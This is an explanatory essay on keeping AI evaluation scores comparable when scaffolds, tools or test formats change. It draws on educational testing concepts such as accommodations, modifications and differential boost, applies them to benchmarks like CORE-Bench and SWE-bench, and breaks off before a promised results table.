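# Keeping AI evaluation results comparable when test formats must change

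## What comparable scores are and why test formats change

Score comparability is the degree to which results from two tests, or two versions of one test, support the same conclusions about the test taker. Schools have long had to consider it because they give the same exam on paper and on screen, in large print and in Braille, and with and without extra time. People who evaluate AI models now have to consider it too, because they sometimes have to replace the software that runs their tests and then need to know whether a new score is comparable to an old one.

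In late 2025, the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking hosted at Princeton University, tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard. Each of the 45 tasks supplies the code and data of a published scientific paper, and the model has to install the required software, run the code and answer questions about the results. Opus 4.5 solved 42% of the tasks with CORE-Agent, the team's own agent software. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, and it scored 78%. Correcting grading errors raised that score to 95%, according to the HAL team's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

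Other models moved by different amounts, and one moved the other way. The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives these results from before the grading corrections, with one run behind each:

| Model | Solved with CORE-Agent | Solved with Claude Code | Change in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 of 45 (42%) | 35 of 45 (78%) | +16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 45 (44%) | 28 of 45 (62%) | +8 |
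| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 of 45 (33%) | 21 of 45 (47%) | +6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 23 of 45 (51%) | 19 of 45 (42%) | −4 |

Opus 4.1 fell from first place to last. The HAL team said it was unsure why and offered two guesses. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, so the 78% would partly reflect that tuning. Alternatively, CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one, and the 42% would then understate what Opus 4.5 could do.

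In a follow-up, *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found 15 faulty tasks in CORE-Bench Hard and 20 that allowed shortcuts, and built a corrected version with 39 tasks. On that version, Opus 4.5 scored 82% with CORE-Agent and 90% with Claude Code. The gap was far smaller than before, but the tasks had changed too, so the follow-up did not settle the matter.

### Benchmarks, scaffolds, tools and modalities

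A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. For each one, the model receives the report and the project's code and has to fix the problem. Automatic tests then check the fix.

A language model on its own only takes in text, and perhaps images or sound, and produces output. To repair a program, it needs a scaffold, the software that prompts it, carries out its commands and decides when it must stop. In *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI describes the simple loop it uses. The model chooses an action, receives the result and a reminder of how much text it may still process, and chooses again. Tool access means the programs the scaffold lets the model use. Epoch AI provides a command line and two ways of editing files, and blocks the internet so that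 models cannot look up the human solutions.

Modality is the form in which a question reaches the model, such as text, image or speech. Changing the scaffold can unintentionally change the modality. In CORE-Bench, some answers can come from either a plotted figure or the text that the code prints. Nadgir and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 took its answer from an image 62% of the time with the CORE-Agent scaffold and 3% of the time with Claude Code.

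A score measures a system, which is a model together with its scaffold, tools and budget. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that readers nevertheless treat the same score as a property of the model when they compare models, as a sign of the field's progress when they follow a benchmark, and as a property of the whole agent when they decide what to deploy. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. This 9.5-point difference is larger than many of the gains developers announce for new models.

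### What the test is for

Educational testing starts from the construct, which the *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines as the concept or characteristic that a test is designed to measure. The construct is knowledge of history for a history exam, and the ability to reproduce a paper's results from its code for CORE-Bench Hard.

Construct-irrelevant variance is the part of the differences between scores that comes from anything other than what the test is meant to measure. For example, a student who cannot read small print loses marks in history because of poor eyesight. Lovett, in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, calls reading the page an access skill, meaning one that the student needs to take the test but that the examiner isn't trying to measure. Similarly, an AI agent can lose marks for reasons unrelated to its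 skill at the task. Anthropic describes how the software that hosts an agent's workspace may shut it down over a momentary rise in memory use, ending a run that would have succeeded.

An accommodation changes how a test is given without changing the construct it measures. Lovett gives the example of reading history questions aloud to a student with a severe visual impairment. For an AI model, an evaluator might type out an algebra problem that existed only as a picture, so that a model without vision can attempt it. Providing spare memory to absorb brief spikes would also be an accommodation, as long as the evaluation isn't meant to measure memory efficiency.

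A modification is a change to a test that alters the construct, meaning what the test measures. Reading the test aloud to students can be a modification if it is a reading test. DePascale and Gong's *Comparability of Individual Students' Scores on the "Same Test"* recounts how American states argued over this case, and the answer depended on whether their tests covered decoding written words or only understanding a passage. Similarly, allowing web search modifies a test of an AI model's recall from training, because the score then also reflects how well the model finds information.

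The same change can thus be an accommodation on one test and a modification on another, and if the construct is vague, it is unclear which one it is. For example, some agents on the CORE-Bench leaderboard pass images to a second model. If reading a figure is part of reproducing a paper, this is a modification, because the second model does some of the work being tested. If only running the code matters, it is an accommodation that removes an obstacle. Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025), in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, argue that the target construct is a hidden source of ambiguity in any definition of accessibility. Lovett adds that even with a clear definition, testers often do not know whether an accommodation has kept scores comparable and can find out only from data.

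### Three strengths of comparability

Bennett writes in *Interpreting Test-Score Comparisons* that comparisons are strongest when similar groups take the same test under the same conditions at the same time, and that every departure from this weakens them. Changing the format is one such departure. The weakened comparison may still support some claims but not others.

**Interchangeable scores.** For DePascale and Gong, the basic question is whether a student would have received the same score on the other form of the test. If so, 70% means the same on both forms, and an evaluator can plot old and new results on one graph or judge them against the same pass mark. Epoch AI treats results from before and after a minor software update in February 2026 this way because it expects the update not to affect scores. That is reasonable for a small change, but measuring the effect would give stronger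 support.

**The same ranking.** A new format may raise or lower every score while the better model stays ahead. A score has four parts:

score = overall average + model effect + format effect + model-by-format effect

The format effect is the same for every model, so it cancels out when comparing two models tested in the same format. The model-by-format effect is the extra gain or loss of a particular model in a particular format. It remains in the comparison and can reverse the models' order. In the CORE-Bench table, the four models gained an average of 6.5 tasks from the move to Claude Code. If each had gained 6.5, their order would have stayed the same. Instead, the ranking changed because Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 tasks more than the average and Opus 4.1 fell 10.5 short of it.

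Even when a ranking holds, it does not justify comparing one model's old score with another model's new one. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed nine agent benchmarks and found absolute scores substantially less reliable than rankings on all of them.

The SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, measure similar abilities on different scales. Much the same is true of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which both test how well models repair real software. The public part of Pro has 731 tasks in four programming languages, and a model that scores far lower on it than on Verified has not become worse. Comparing such scores requires a conversion, which test specialists call linking, but most conversions do not make the scores interchangeable. Models with similar scores may also rank in a different order on each test, because each test samples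 the ability differently.

How much comparability an evaluator needs depends on the decision. If a company has promised extra safeguards once a model passes 50% on a test, and then changes the test's format, it needs the old and new scores to be interchangeable. A customer choosing between two models needs only a ranking. A claim that coding ability has improved over several years and several generations of tests requires at least a defensible conversion between their scores.

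### Why formats change

Evaluators often have to change a test, even though leaving it alone would be the simplest way to keep scores comparable. Some models accept only text, so a question with a diagram needs another form. Others cannot issue tool calls, which are structured requests for the scaffold to run a program, so they need a scaffold that extracts commands from ordinary text. Scores also depend on how evaluators connect to the model. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, the developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on a customer-service benchmark between its own programming interface and the one most evaluators use.

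Test formats also change because evaluation software becomes outdated. On 12 February 2026 Epoch AI replaced its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified, along with the task environments and the limits on text, and scores rose significantly. Epoch AI re-ran key models and now leaves the older results off its main graph, which avoids a false comparison but shortens the record. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has also had to change its evaluation software. Re-running is possible only while the old models remain available, and once developers withdraw a model, it can't be scored in the new format.

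Tests also become too easy. The evaluation company Vals AI has archived its SWE-bench Verified page, where the top score was 97% on 1 September 2026 (Vals AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) moved its public dashboard to the test's harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro (CAIS, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*), and runs every model there through the same scaffold.

Other changes fix faults in the test. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* says that the original SWE-bench sometimes rejected correct solutions. OpenAI built the Verified version in 2024 to address this, and has since stopped using that version too. The faults in CORE-Bench became apparent only when a model was good enough to run into them. The HAL team had to drop one task because the data for its underlying paper was no longer online, so a test can change even when its owner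 does nothing.

Schools also face most of these pressures. The Center for Assessment's *Comparability of Scores on the Same Test* lists new devices, a new testing contractor and cheaper question types among the common threats to comparability. AI evaluators face such changes more often, sometimes within a single table of results. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on business software, tested some systems on different versions of its tasks and warns readers not to treat the overall ranking as definitive.

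### How AI models differ from students

A student who takes an exam twice remembers questions, gets tired and learns from the practice. Testers therefore generally cannot collect repeated results from one person under identical conditions, and have to estimate the error in a score from group data, as the NCME glossary notes. A model can take both the old and new formats in fresh sessions, with no memory of earlier ones, as often as the budget allows. This makes some comparisons possible that schools can only approximate.

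The advantage is limited because a fresh session does not erase what a model learned from test questions in its training data. The evaluator must also be sure that each run uses the same model. When Epoch AI ran open models through different hosting companies, some cut answers short, and one ignored the setting for how long the model should reason.

Results also vary from run to run. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with the scaffolds supplied with a customer-service benchmark, using 15 tasks and one attempt at each. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by as much as 0.267, or four tasks. But the noise in a single attempt was about 0.133, or two tasks, even at the models' least random setting. With so few tasks, a modest scaffold effect is hard to tell from chance. Repeating the test reduces this noise. Epoch AI ran an older Claude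 model 16 times on a science benchmark and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points, whereas Anthropic had reported 65%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of that size, and Epoch AI attributes it to different settings.

The small number of models is harder to overcome. A state examination has thousands of test takers, while the main dataset of Hardy and colleagues has 54 models, counting one model at two reasoning settings as two. Only nine appear on every benchmark. Many of the 54 also share a developer and similar training data, so they tend to succeed and fail together. Running each model more times makes its score more precise but adds no new test takers. Having so few independent models weakens every method that schools base on large groups of independent students.

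### The order of work

An evaluator who has to change a test format first decides, before looking at any scores, whether the change affects the skill being tested. The evaluator then checks which models benefit, because a change that only removes an obstacle should help the models that face the obstacle much more than those that do not. Next, the evaluator gives the same models both formats and looks for individual questions that became easier or harder compared with the rest. The evaluator considers converting scores from one format to the other only after these checks. Finally, the published report has to state what changed and which comparisons with earlier scores still hold. These steps apply to new ways of presenting and answering questions, new scaffolds, and changes in tools, time or computing budget, although the evidence differs a good deal between these kinds of change.

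## Deciding whether a change affects the skill being tested

An evaluator decides whether a change affects the skill being tested by working out which skills the test requires and which of them the change touches. The evaluator does this before running any model, because once the scores are known, it is tempting to define the skill in a way that makes the preferred score valid. Much research on test changes starts instead by measuring which test-takers gain from them. Dembitzer and Kettler (2018), in *Testing Adaptations*, argue that other evidence may be a better first step, because so much depends on how the tester defines the skill.

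### Sorting the skills

The National Academies' *Articulating Validation Arguments* sets out a procedure for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks what American students know. It comes down to four steps:

1. Write down the claim, meaning the conclusion about the test taker that the score has to support.
2. List every skill that a question requires.
3. Sort the skills into target skills, which the claim is about, and access skills, which the test taker needs only in order to take part.
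4. Work out which of these skills the change touches.

Lovett uses an exam in test theory to show how target skills differ from access skills. The target skills include calculating the margin of error around a score. The access skills include seeing the questions, staying attentive to the end and filling in circles on an answer sheet. Lovett adds that access skills come from features of the testing situation that the examiner could change, which helps with doubtful cases. Filling in circles is an access skill because an examiner could accept typed answers and still claim to have measured knowledge of test theory. The examiner could not make that claim after dropping the calculations, so doing them is a target skill.

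For the fourth step, the National Academies describe each change by what it alters, such as the setting, the time allowed, how the question is presented or how the answer is given. Large print changes how the text looks, while reading aloud changes the text from written to spoken and puts another person in the room. A change is an accommodation if it removes the need only for access skills, and a modification if it removes the need for a target skill.

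A review for the National Academies sorted the skills in NAEP's reading and mathematics tests like this:

| Skill | Reading test | Mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding written text | Target | Access |
| Decoding (turning print into words) | Not specified | Not listed |
| Reading fluently | Not specified | Not listed |
| Knowing vocabulary | Access | Target for mathematical terms, access for other words |
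| Reasoning mathematically | Not listed | Target |
| Calculating | Not listed | Target |
| Seeing the question | Access | Access |
| Hearing the directions | Access | Access |

Understanding written text is a target skill on one test and an access skill on the other, so evaluators can classify a skill only once they know what claim the test is meant to support.

The National Academies apply the procedure to an invented fourth-grader, Sue, who has poor eyesight and does badly on a passage about how American colonists kept warm. Her score suggests that she reads below the basic level for her age, but her eyesight could also explain it. Giving her a large-print copy would make eyesight a less likely explanation, and she would still need every skill the test targets. Reading the passage to her would also make eyesight a less likely explanation, but she would not have to decode the words, and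 NAEP had not specified whether decoding was a target skill.

A change can also do too little. *Accessibility of testing within a validity framework*, an Educational Testing Service patent on a formal version of this method, lists signs that a score is invalid, including that the test taker still lacks a necessary access skill or that the test demands too much or too little of the target skill. For example, an evaluator who replaces a large diagram with a written description should check that the description is not too long for the model to process.

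### The dispute over reading aloud

Reading a mathematics test aloud removes only the student's need to read, which is an access skill on that test. *Creating Accessible PARCC Reading Assessments*, by Wiener and Thurlow, reports that most American states let students with disabilities have mathematics, science and other tests read to them without limitation. The person reading aloud still must not help with the target skills, which include mathematical vocabulary, so they may pronounce "perimeter" but not explain it.

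Reading the passage aloud to a student is controversial on a reading test. Advisers to the State of Indiana (2019) divide reading into decoding and understanding, and someone who reads the passage aloud does the decoding for the student.

Sireci (2008), in *Validity Issues in Accommodating Reading Tests*, argues that reading the test aloud probably changes what it measures, because the student has to understand speech instead of print. Unless the two abilities are perfectly correlated, some students will do relatively better listening than reading, and scores from the two versions will not mean the same thing. Sireci accepts that some students with reading disabilities may need the help, but thinks testers should not combine their scores with standard ones. Shanahan, in *Accommodating Reading Comprehension with Listening*, also opposes the change, because elementary students usually understand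 more by listening than by reading, and the tests are meant to measure how well they read.

Wiener and Thurlow made the opposite case to PARCC, a group of states that was building shared tests. PARCC wanted to know whether students could understand complex texts, and did not plan to measure decoding explicitly. A printed test would measure it anyway, because students who cannot decode the words cannot show that they understand the ideas. Wiener and Thurlow also doubt that reading the text aloud turns a reading test into a listening test, because listening tests measure other skills, such as following a series of spoken instructions or judging a speaker's tone. They would limit reading aloud to students who can barely decode, about 1% to 1.5% of those tested.

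The evidence has not settled the matter. Sireci found few studies of reading tests, and their results were mixed. Wiener and Thurlow cite newer ones, including several in which students with disabilities gained more than other students, a pattern called differential boost. They also cite two studies by Cook and colleagues that used factor analysis, a method of estimating from the pattern of answers how many separate abilities a test measures. In the first, a comprehension test taken by 527 fourth-graders and 376 eighth-graders with reading disabilities measured a single ability with or without an audio recording. The second found no change in what a state English test measured among 1,500 fourth-graders with learning disabilities. These findings are weaker evidence than they seem that the skill being tested stayed the same, because factor analysis doesn't identify which ability a test measures,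 and a pure listening test might also measure a single ability.

The two sides largely agree on the rule but disagree about what a reading score should mean. Wiener and Thurlow accept that if a test for younger students covers decoding, almost none of those students should hear it read aloud. Among PARCC's states, 16% allowed reading aloud on reading tests without conditions, 56% allowed it with conditions and 20% prohibited it. Kentucky had an expansive policy because it took reading tests to measure comprehension, according to Education Week's *‘Read Aloud’ Assistance on Common Tests Proves Contentious* (2013). NAEP forbids reading aloud on its 2026 reading test because the test covers reading comprehension and not listening comprehension, according to the State of Maine's *NAEP 2026 English Learners Inclusion Policy Pilot* (2025). Kentucky's and NAEP's policies both make sense, given what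 each test's owner wants the score to mean.

Wiener and Thurlow also suggest reporting decoding and comprehension as separate scores. People who disagree about the construct could then use the same test, as long as each looks at the right score.

### Claims about a model and claims about a system

AI evaluators have to choose whether to use a score to support a claim about a model, such as "this model can solve algebra problems", or about a whole system in use, such as "this homework app can solve the problems its users photograph". This choice rarely comes up in schools.

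If a claim is about a model, the scaffold must do only access work, such as delivering the question, running the model's commands and recording the answer. If the scaffold does part of the work being tested, the score measures the model and the scaffold together. If the claim is about a system, the scaffold is part of what is being tested, and the evaluator should supply exactly what users of the system have.

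Typing out an algebra problem that exists only as a picture is an accommodation if the claim is about the model's algebra, but a modification if the claim is about the homework app, because the app's users send photographs that nobody types out. Lovett describes a similar tension in schools, where a student's score with an accommodation may not predict their performance in a job that doesn't offer it.

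Other changes affect what we can claim about a model but not what we can claim about the system that uses it. For example, adding web search to a test of recall is a modification because it changes the skill being tested, but it is an accommodation when the test is of a research assistant that always has search available.

The right claim depends on who will use the score. A developer comparing a new model with the last one needs a claim about the model, while a company choosing a product needs a claim about the system. A safety evaluator may want to know what someone could do with a model after adding tools, in which case the claim should name those tools. "The model can do this" is too vague because it leaves open how much help the model had.

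### One benchmark, three formats and two claims

Suppose a benchmark has 100 bar charts, each with a question such as "Which of these four firms increased its sales most over the year?" To answer, a test taker has to make out the image, match the bars to the legend, read their heights against the axis, subtract, and give the answer in the required form.

The first claim is that the model can answer questions about charts by looking at them. For this claim, the target skills are matching the bars, reading their heights and subtracting. The access skills are reading small print and giving the answer in the required form.

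The second claim is that a product correctly answers questions about charts its users upload. The product includes an image-processing tool that measures the bars and returns their values.

| Format | Who or what reads the chart | Claim about the model | Claim about the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone | The model | Original format, which fits the claim | Original format, but without a tool that users have, so it may understate the product |
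| Values typed out as text | A person | Modification: subtraction is the only target skill left | Modification: users upload images, and nobody types out the values for them |
| Image with the measuring tool | The tool, when the model calls it | Modification: the tool does part of the target work | Accommodation: the product takes the test as its users have it |

Suppose the model answers 60% of the questions correctly from the images, 90% from the typed values and 85% with the tool. The 60% is the score for the claim about the model, and the 85% is the score for the claim about the product. Publishing 85% as the model's own chart-reading score would overstate that ability by 25 points. The 90% supports neither claim, but it helps explain the model's errors. The model can evidently do most of the subtraction, so most of its errors on the images probably come from reading the charts.

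A small change in the claim can change these labels. If the first claim were that the model can reason about business data, reading the chart would be an access skill and typing out the values would be an accommodation. The typed version would still have to leave the reasoning to the model, so it could list sales figures but not note that one firm "grew fastest", which would give away the answer.

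A tool that only enlarges part of the image is an accommodation under the first claim, like large print, because the model still has to match the bars and read their heights. If the product automatically converted every chart into text, the evaluator could use that text to test the product. A careful transcription by a person would still be a modification, because it would hide the converter's mistakes.

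### Disputed and missing constructs

Whether a change affects the skill being tested depends on how the construct is defined, and experts may disagree about that. Sireci advises test owners to define the construct clearly, list the likely sources of construct-irrelevant variance, and ask a group of subject experts how a change would affect the construct. O’Riordan and Domaleski (2020), in *A Framework to Support States in the Selection, Documentation, and Use*, say that one form of evidence a state can offer is a description of the construct with reasons why the change leaves it intact. For an AI benchmark, several experts could separately sort skills into those that belong to the construct and those that don't, before seeing any scores. If they disagree about a skill, the evaluator can narrow the claim until it no longer depends on that skill, or judge the change both with the skill included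 in the construct and with it excluded.

Even detailed documentation can leave it unclear what a test is meant to measure. NAEP's reading framework acknowledged that questions are harder when they require more background knowledge but, according to the National Academies, did not make clear whether that knowledge was part of what the test assessed. A benchmark of financial charts raises the same problem if some questions use accounting terms.

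Many AI benchmarks give evaluators much less information about what is being tested. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks using the results of 53 models. The documentation often didn't clearly define the concept being tested, so the researchers took short phrases from the original papers and grouped similar ones. For example, they put a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety dataset" together under safety detection. An evaluator who changes a benchmark like this has to write the missing claim about what it measures. That claim can guide the new version, but people may have understood the old scores differently.

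A benchmark may also measure something other than its stated concept. BBQ-accuracy is supposed to measure bias, but Desai and colleagues found that it ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. In some cases, benchmarks with a similar design, such as the same scoring format, agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept. A new format could therefore reorder the models even if it seems to affect only access skills.

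The list of skills also reflects how a person would do the task, and a model may do it differently. It might answer a question from the chart's title, or remember the chart from its training data, without reading the bars. Evaluators can find such differences in records of earlier runs. For example, Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code rarely used the figures in CORE-Bench, so an evaluator who had listed reading figures as a required skill would have been wrong.

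## Testing whether a change removes an obstacle or makes the test easier

Once an evaluator has judged that a change affects only access skills, they can use test results to check whether that judgement is plausible by looking at which test-takers gain from the change. If all of them gain equally, the change may just have made the test easier.

### The interaction hypothesis and differential boost

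The interaction hypothesis is the prediction that an accommodation raises the scores of students who need it and leaves other students' scores unchanged. Researchers test it with a two-by-two design, in which they give the old and the new format both to students who need the change and to students who do not. This produces four average scores, from which they work out each group's gain and then the difference between the gains:

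interaction = gain of students who need the change − gain of other students

Suppose students with disabilities score 10 points higher in the new format. The format may have removed an obstacle, or it may have made the questions easier for everyone. Students without disabilities don't face the obstacle, so their gain is an estimate of how much easier the test became. If they also gain 10 points, the interaction (the difference between the two groups' gains) is zero, and there is no evidence that the change helped with a disability in particular.

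Differential boost is a weaker prediction that allows both groups to gain, as long as the students who need the change gain more. In *Multiple Constructs and Effects of Accommodations on Accommodated Test Scores*, Cawthon, Ho and colleagues (2009) trace the idea to a 1994 article by S. E. Phillips on high-stakes tests. Phillips listed five questions for testers to ask before granting an accommodation. One of them, in Lovett's updated version, is whether the accommodation would also raise the scores of students without disabilities.

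### What studies of students found

Sireci, Li and Scarpati, in *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, found more than 150 papers on accommodations, but only 38 studies that analysed results from accommodated tests. In 21 of these, the researchers assigned students to a format at random. The rest are weaker evidence, because students who receive an accommodation in ordinary testing differ from their classmates in many other ways.

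In most studies relevant to the interaction hypothesis, every group gained, but students with disabilities and students still learning English generally gained more than the others. Sireci and colleagues therefore proposed replacing the strict hypothesis with the weaker one.

The National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004), for which Sireci and colleagues wrote their review, lists 14 experiments on students with disabilities. Six found an interaction, two found a partial one and six found none. Of the six that found none, four showed no gain for students with disabilities and two showed gains for students both with and without disabilities. The six positive entries do not all fully support the strict hypothesis, which requires that other students gain nothing. Four of them record only that students with disabilities improved or gained more.

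*A Meta-Analysis of Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (Vanchu-Orosco, 2012) pooled 119 results from 34 studies. Accommodations raised the scores of students with disabilities by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, and those of other students by 0.17. These gains would move a student from the middle of a typical group to about the 62nd and 57th percentiles, respectively. Vanchu-Orosco takes the larger gain for students with disabilities as support for differential boost. But the results count against the strict hypothesis that other students gain nothing, because those students gained more than half as much as students with disabilities.

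The gains behind these averages vary a lot. In a further analysis by Vanchu-Orosco, features of the test explained 35% of the differences in how much students with disabilities gained, features of the students explained 22%, and the accommodation itself explained only 7%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a change that worked on one test will work on another.

A diagnosis is also only a rough guide to who needs a change. Changing how a test was presented raised the scores of students with disabilities by 0.22 standard deviations overall, but by 0.36 among those with learning disabilities. Cawthon and colleagues cite research in which poor readers gained more than skilled readers from hearing a test read aloud. The National Research Council lists a study in which teachers could not accurately predict which students would benefit. Sireci and colleagues quote an earlier review that called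 for independent measures of whether each student in a study needs the accommodation.

### Disagreements over what the gains mean

A change can help everyone and still be fair. For example, plainer wording in a science test may help native English speakers as well as students who are learning English, but it is hard to see why that would invalidate the learners' scores. Sireci and colleagues argue that a change is not unfair just because other students gain from it, as long as the students who need it gain significantly more. The standard conditions may be too strict for everyone. When a change helps students in general, Lovett advises testers to check again whether it affects the target skills, or to consider building it into the test for all students.

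Giving everyone the change also deals with the complaint that only some students receive a benefit that would help them all. But the new scores still aren't comparable with the old ones, because the test is now easier for everybody.

Researchers also disagree about how large the extra gain has to be. Cawthon and colleagues describe studies in which students with learning disabilities gained somewhat more from extra time than other students did, but the researchers thought the difference was too small to show that the extra time had removed a barrier. An evaluator can avoid this argument by deciding, before running the test, how large an extra gain would count as evidence.

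A more serious objection is that even a large boost does not prove that the test still measures the same skill. The National Research Council illustrates this with an invented spelling test. Students write down words that a teacher reads out, and a week later they take an equally difficult test, this time with a dictionary if they ask for one. The students who are learning English improve and the native speakers do not. This result fits the interaction hypothesis, but looking up a word is a different skill from knowing how to spell it. The native speakers may not have improved because they were reluctant to ask for a dictionary, or because their high first scores left little room to improve.

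The Council proposes comparing the scores with an outside measure of the same skill. On the SAT, this exposed a problem that score gains alone could not. Students with learning disabilities who had received much more time on the test later earned lower college grades than their scores predicted. But their college grades matched their high-school grades, which suggests that the extra time had inflated their test scores. Good outside measures are scarce in schools, where teachers' ratings and grades are unreliable. They should be easier to find for AI models, because an evaluator can give a model a second test of the same skill without the obstacle.

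An interaction can also arise because scores moved in the group the change wasn't meant to help. Sireci and colleagues point out that in one study of mathematics questions in simplified English, the gap between English learners and native speakers narrowed because the native speakers did worse, not because the learners did much better. The evaluator should therefore report all four averages as well as the interaction.

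### Applying the design to AI models

AI models have no diagnosis to show which of them need the change, so the evaluator has to test the access skill separately. If the obstacle is the required answer format, the evaluator can give each model finished answers and ask it to put them in that format. If the obstacle is seeing an image, the evaluator can ask the model to draw a box around every object of a certain kind, as in *See, Think, Use* (2026), or to describe the image before being shown the question, as in *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026).

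The check should use different material from the main test and require as little of the target skill as possible, but it should require a similar access skill. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that failures to follow an answer format depended on the type of task as well as on the model. On tasks that involved extracting information from a text, small Llama 3 models failed far more often than Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, which almost never did. A model that formats short answers correctly may still format long ones incorrectly.

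The evaluator also has to set the pass mark for the check before seeing any results from the main test. If the evaluator skips the check and assumes the models with the lowest old scores need help, chance alone can produce an interaction. Suppose two models would each average 50% over many runs, but in a single run one scores 45% and the other 55%. In the next run, both will on average score 50%, whatever the format. The lower model appears to gain 5 points and the higher one to lose 5, so a change that had no effect appears to produce a 10-point interaction.

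Choosing questions by their results causes the same problem. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 questions, selected the 115 on which small models had done better than large ones, and then asked seven models to answer those briefly. The large models' score rose 26.3 points from 40.2%, and the small models' score fell 3.1 points from 84.4%. Long answers may well have been hurting the large models. However, the selected questions included some that the large models happened to miss with the first prompt, and they would have answered a few of those correctly with almost any new prompt, so the gain is probably overstated. Testing the request for brief answers on all 1,485 questions, or on a fresh set, would have avoided this.

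Here is how the full design might work. Suppose a mathematics benchmark accepts answers only in a strict machine-readable format. A new version accepts ordinary sentences, and a program extracts the answer from them. The evaluator gives 12 models 50 finished answers each to put into the strict format, with a pass mark of 48. Six models pass and six fail. All 12 then take the benchmark in both formats, with these average results:

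| Group | Old format | New format | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that failed the check | 40% | 62% | 22 points |
| Models that passed the check | 70% | 73% | 3 points |

The interaction is 22 − 3 = 19 points. The 3 points are an estimate of how much easier the new format is for a model that had no trouble with the old one. The other 19 points are what we would expect if the strict format had been hiding mathematical ability. The gap between the groups fell from 30 points to 11, so trouble with the format may explain most of the original gap. The remaining 11 points could reflect a real difference in mathematical ability.

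The result does not prove that the new version still measures mathematics alone. If the extraction program also corrected small arithmetic errors, the weaker models would probably gain the most, and the table could look the same. The evaluator can test for this by running the program on wrong answers and checking that they stay wrong.

The 19-point estimate is also uncertain. If the gains within each group had a standard deviation of 8 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9 to 29 points with six models per group, and from about 1 to 37 with three. Adding questions can't make up for having too few models when the models really do respond differently.

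Other results would support other conclusions:

| Models that fail the check | Models that pass it | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Gain clearly | Hardly change | The change probably removed an obstacle. Whether the target skill is intact still needs separate evidence. |
| Gain more | Gain less | The change may have removed an obstacle, but it also made the test easier. Every model should take the new format. |
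| Gain | Gain equally | The test became easier, or the change removed an obstacle that all the models faced. The gains cannot show which. |
| Hardly change | Hardly change | The obstacle was not lowering scores, or the new format did not remove it. |
| Gain less | Gain more | The new format may require another skill that the first group lacks. |
| Gain | Lose | The change probably removed one obstacle and added another. |

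### How a ceiling can mislead

A model that already scores 92% can gain at most 8 points, so a comparison in points favours models that start lower. Suppose the models that fail a check are also weak at the target skill, and the models that pass it are strong:

| Group | Old format | New format | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak models | 50% | 62% | 12 | 0.49 |
| Strong models | 92% | 96% | 4 | 0.74 |

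In points, the weak models gained 8 more than the strong ones, which looks like differential boost. Log-odds are another way to measure the same gains. For a share of correct answers *p*, the formula is:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The weak models went from one right answer per wrong answer to about 1.6, and the strong models went from 11.5 to 24, so the strong models gained more on this scale. They also reduced their error rate by a larger proportion, halving it from 8% to 4%, while the weak models reduced theirs by only about a quarter, from 50% to 38%.

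Percentage points measure how many more tasks a model solves. Log-odds are better suited to comparing gains at different levels because they stretch out differences near 0% and 100%, but they become infinite at those two scores. When the two scales disagree about which group gained more, the evaluator can conclude that both groups gained, but not that the change helped one of them more. Adding harder questions, so that the strong models no longer start near the top, may show which group the change helped more.

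The earlier mathematics example does not have this problem. Its gains of 22 and 3 points are about 0.90 and 0.15 in log-odds, so the models that failed the check gained more on both scales. An interaction is even safer to interpret when one group gains and the other loses, because the changes have opposite signs on any sensible scale.

Low scores can also hide a boost. Guessing gets 25% on questions with four options, so a model that lacks the target skill will stay near 25% in both formats, even if the change completely removes an obstacle.

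### AI studies that come close

No published AI study appears to have used the complete design, which checks the access skill separately and tests several models on each side of the pass mark, each in both formats. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) comes closest. It studied whether models can match an answer to its letter, which is an access skill on a multiple-choice test.

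One check presents each question with its options in every possible order (24 orders for four options) and records how often the model picks its most frequent answer. A model that always chooses "A" scores 25%, because each answer is labelled "A" in a quarter of the orders. A model that always chooses the same answer, whatever its letter, scores 100%, even if that answer is wrong. The check therefore measures how well a model matches letters to answers, without requiring it to know the subject. GPT-3 scored about half as high as two later OpenAI models, InstructGPT and Codex.

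Robinson and colleagues then gave all three models a science test in two formats. In the lettered format, the model saw all the options and chose a letter. In the cloze format, it saw only the question, and the researchers calculated how probable the model found each answer as a continuation. These are the results, using the best of three ways of scoring the cloze format:

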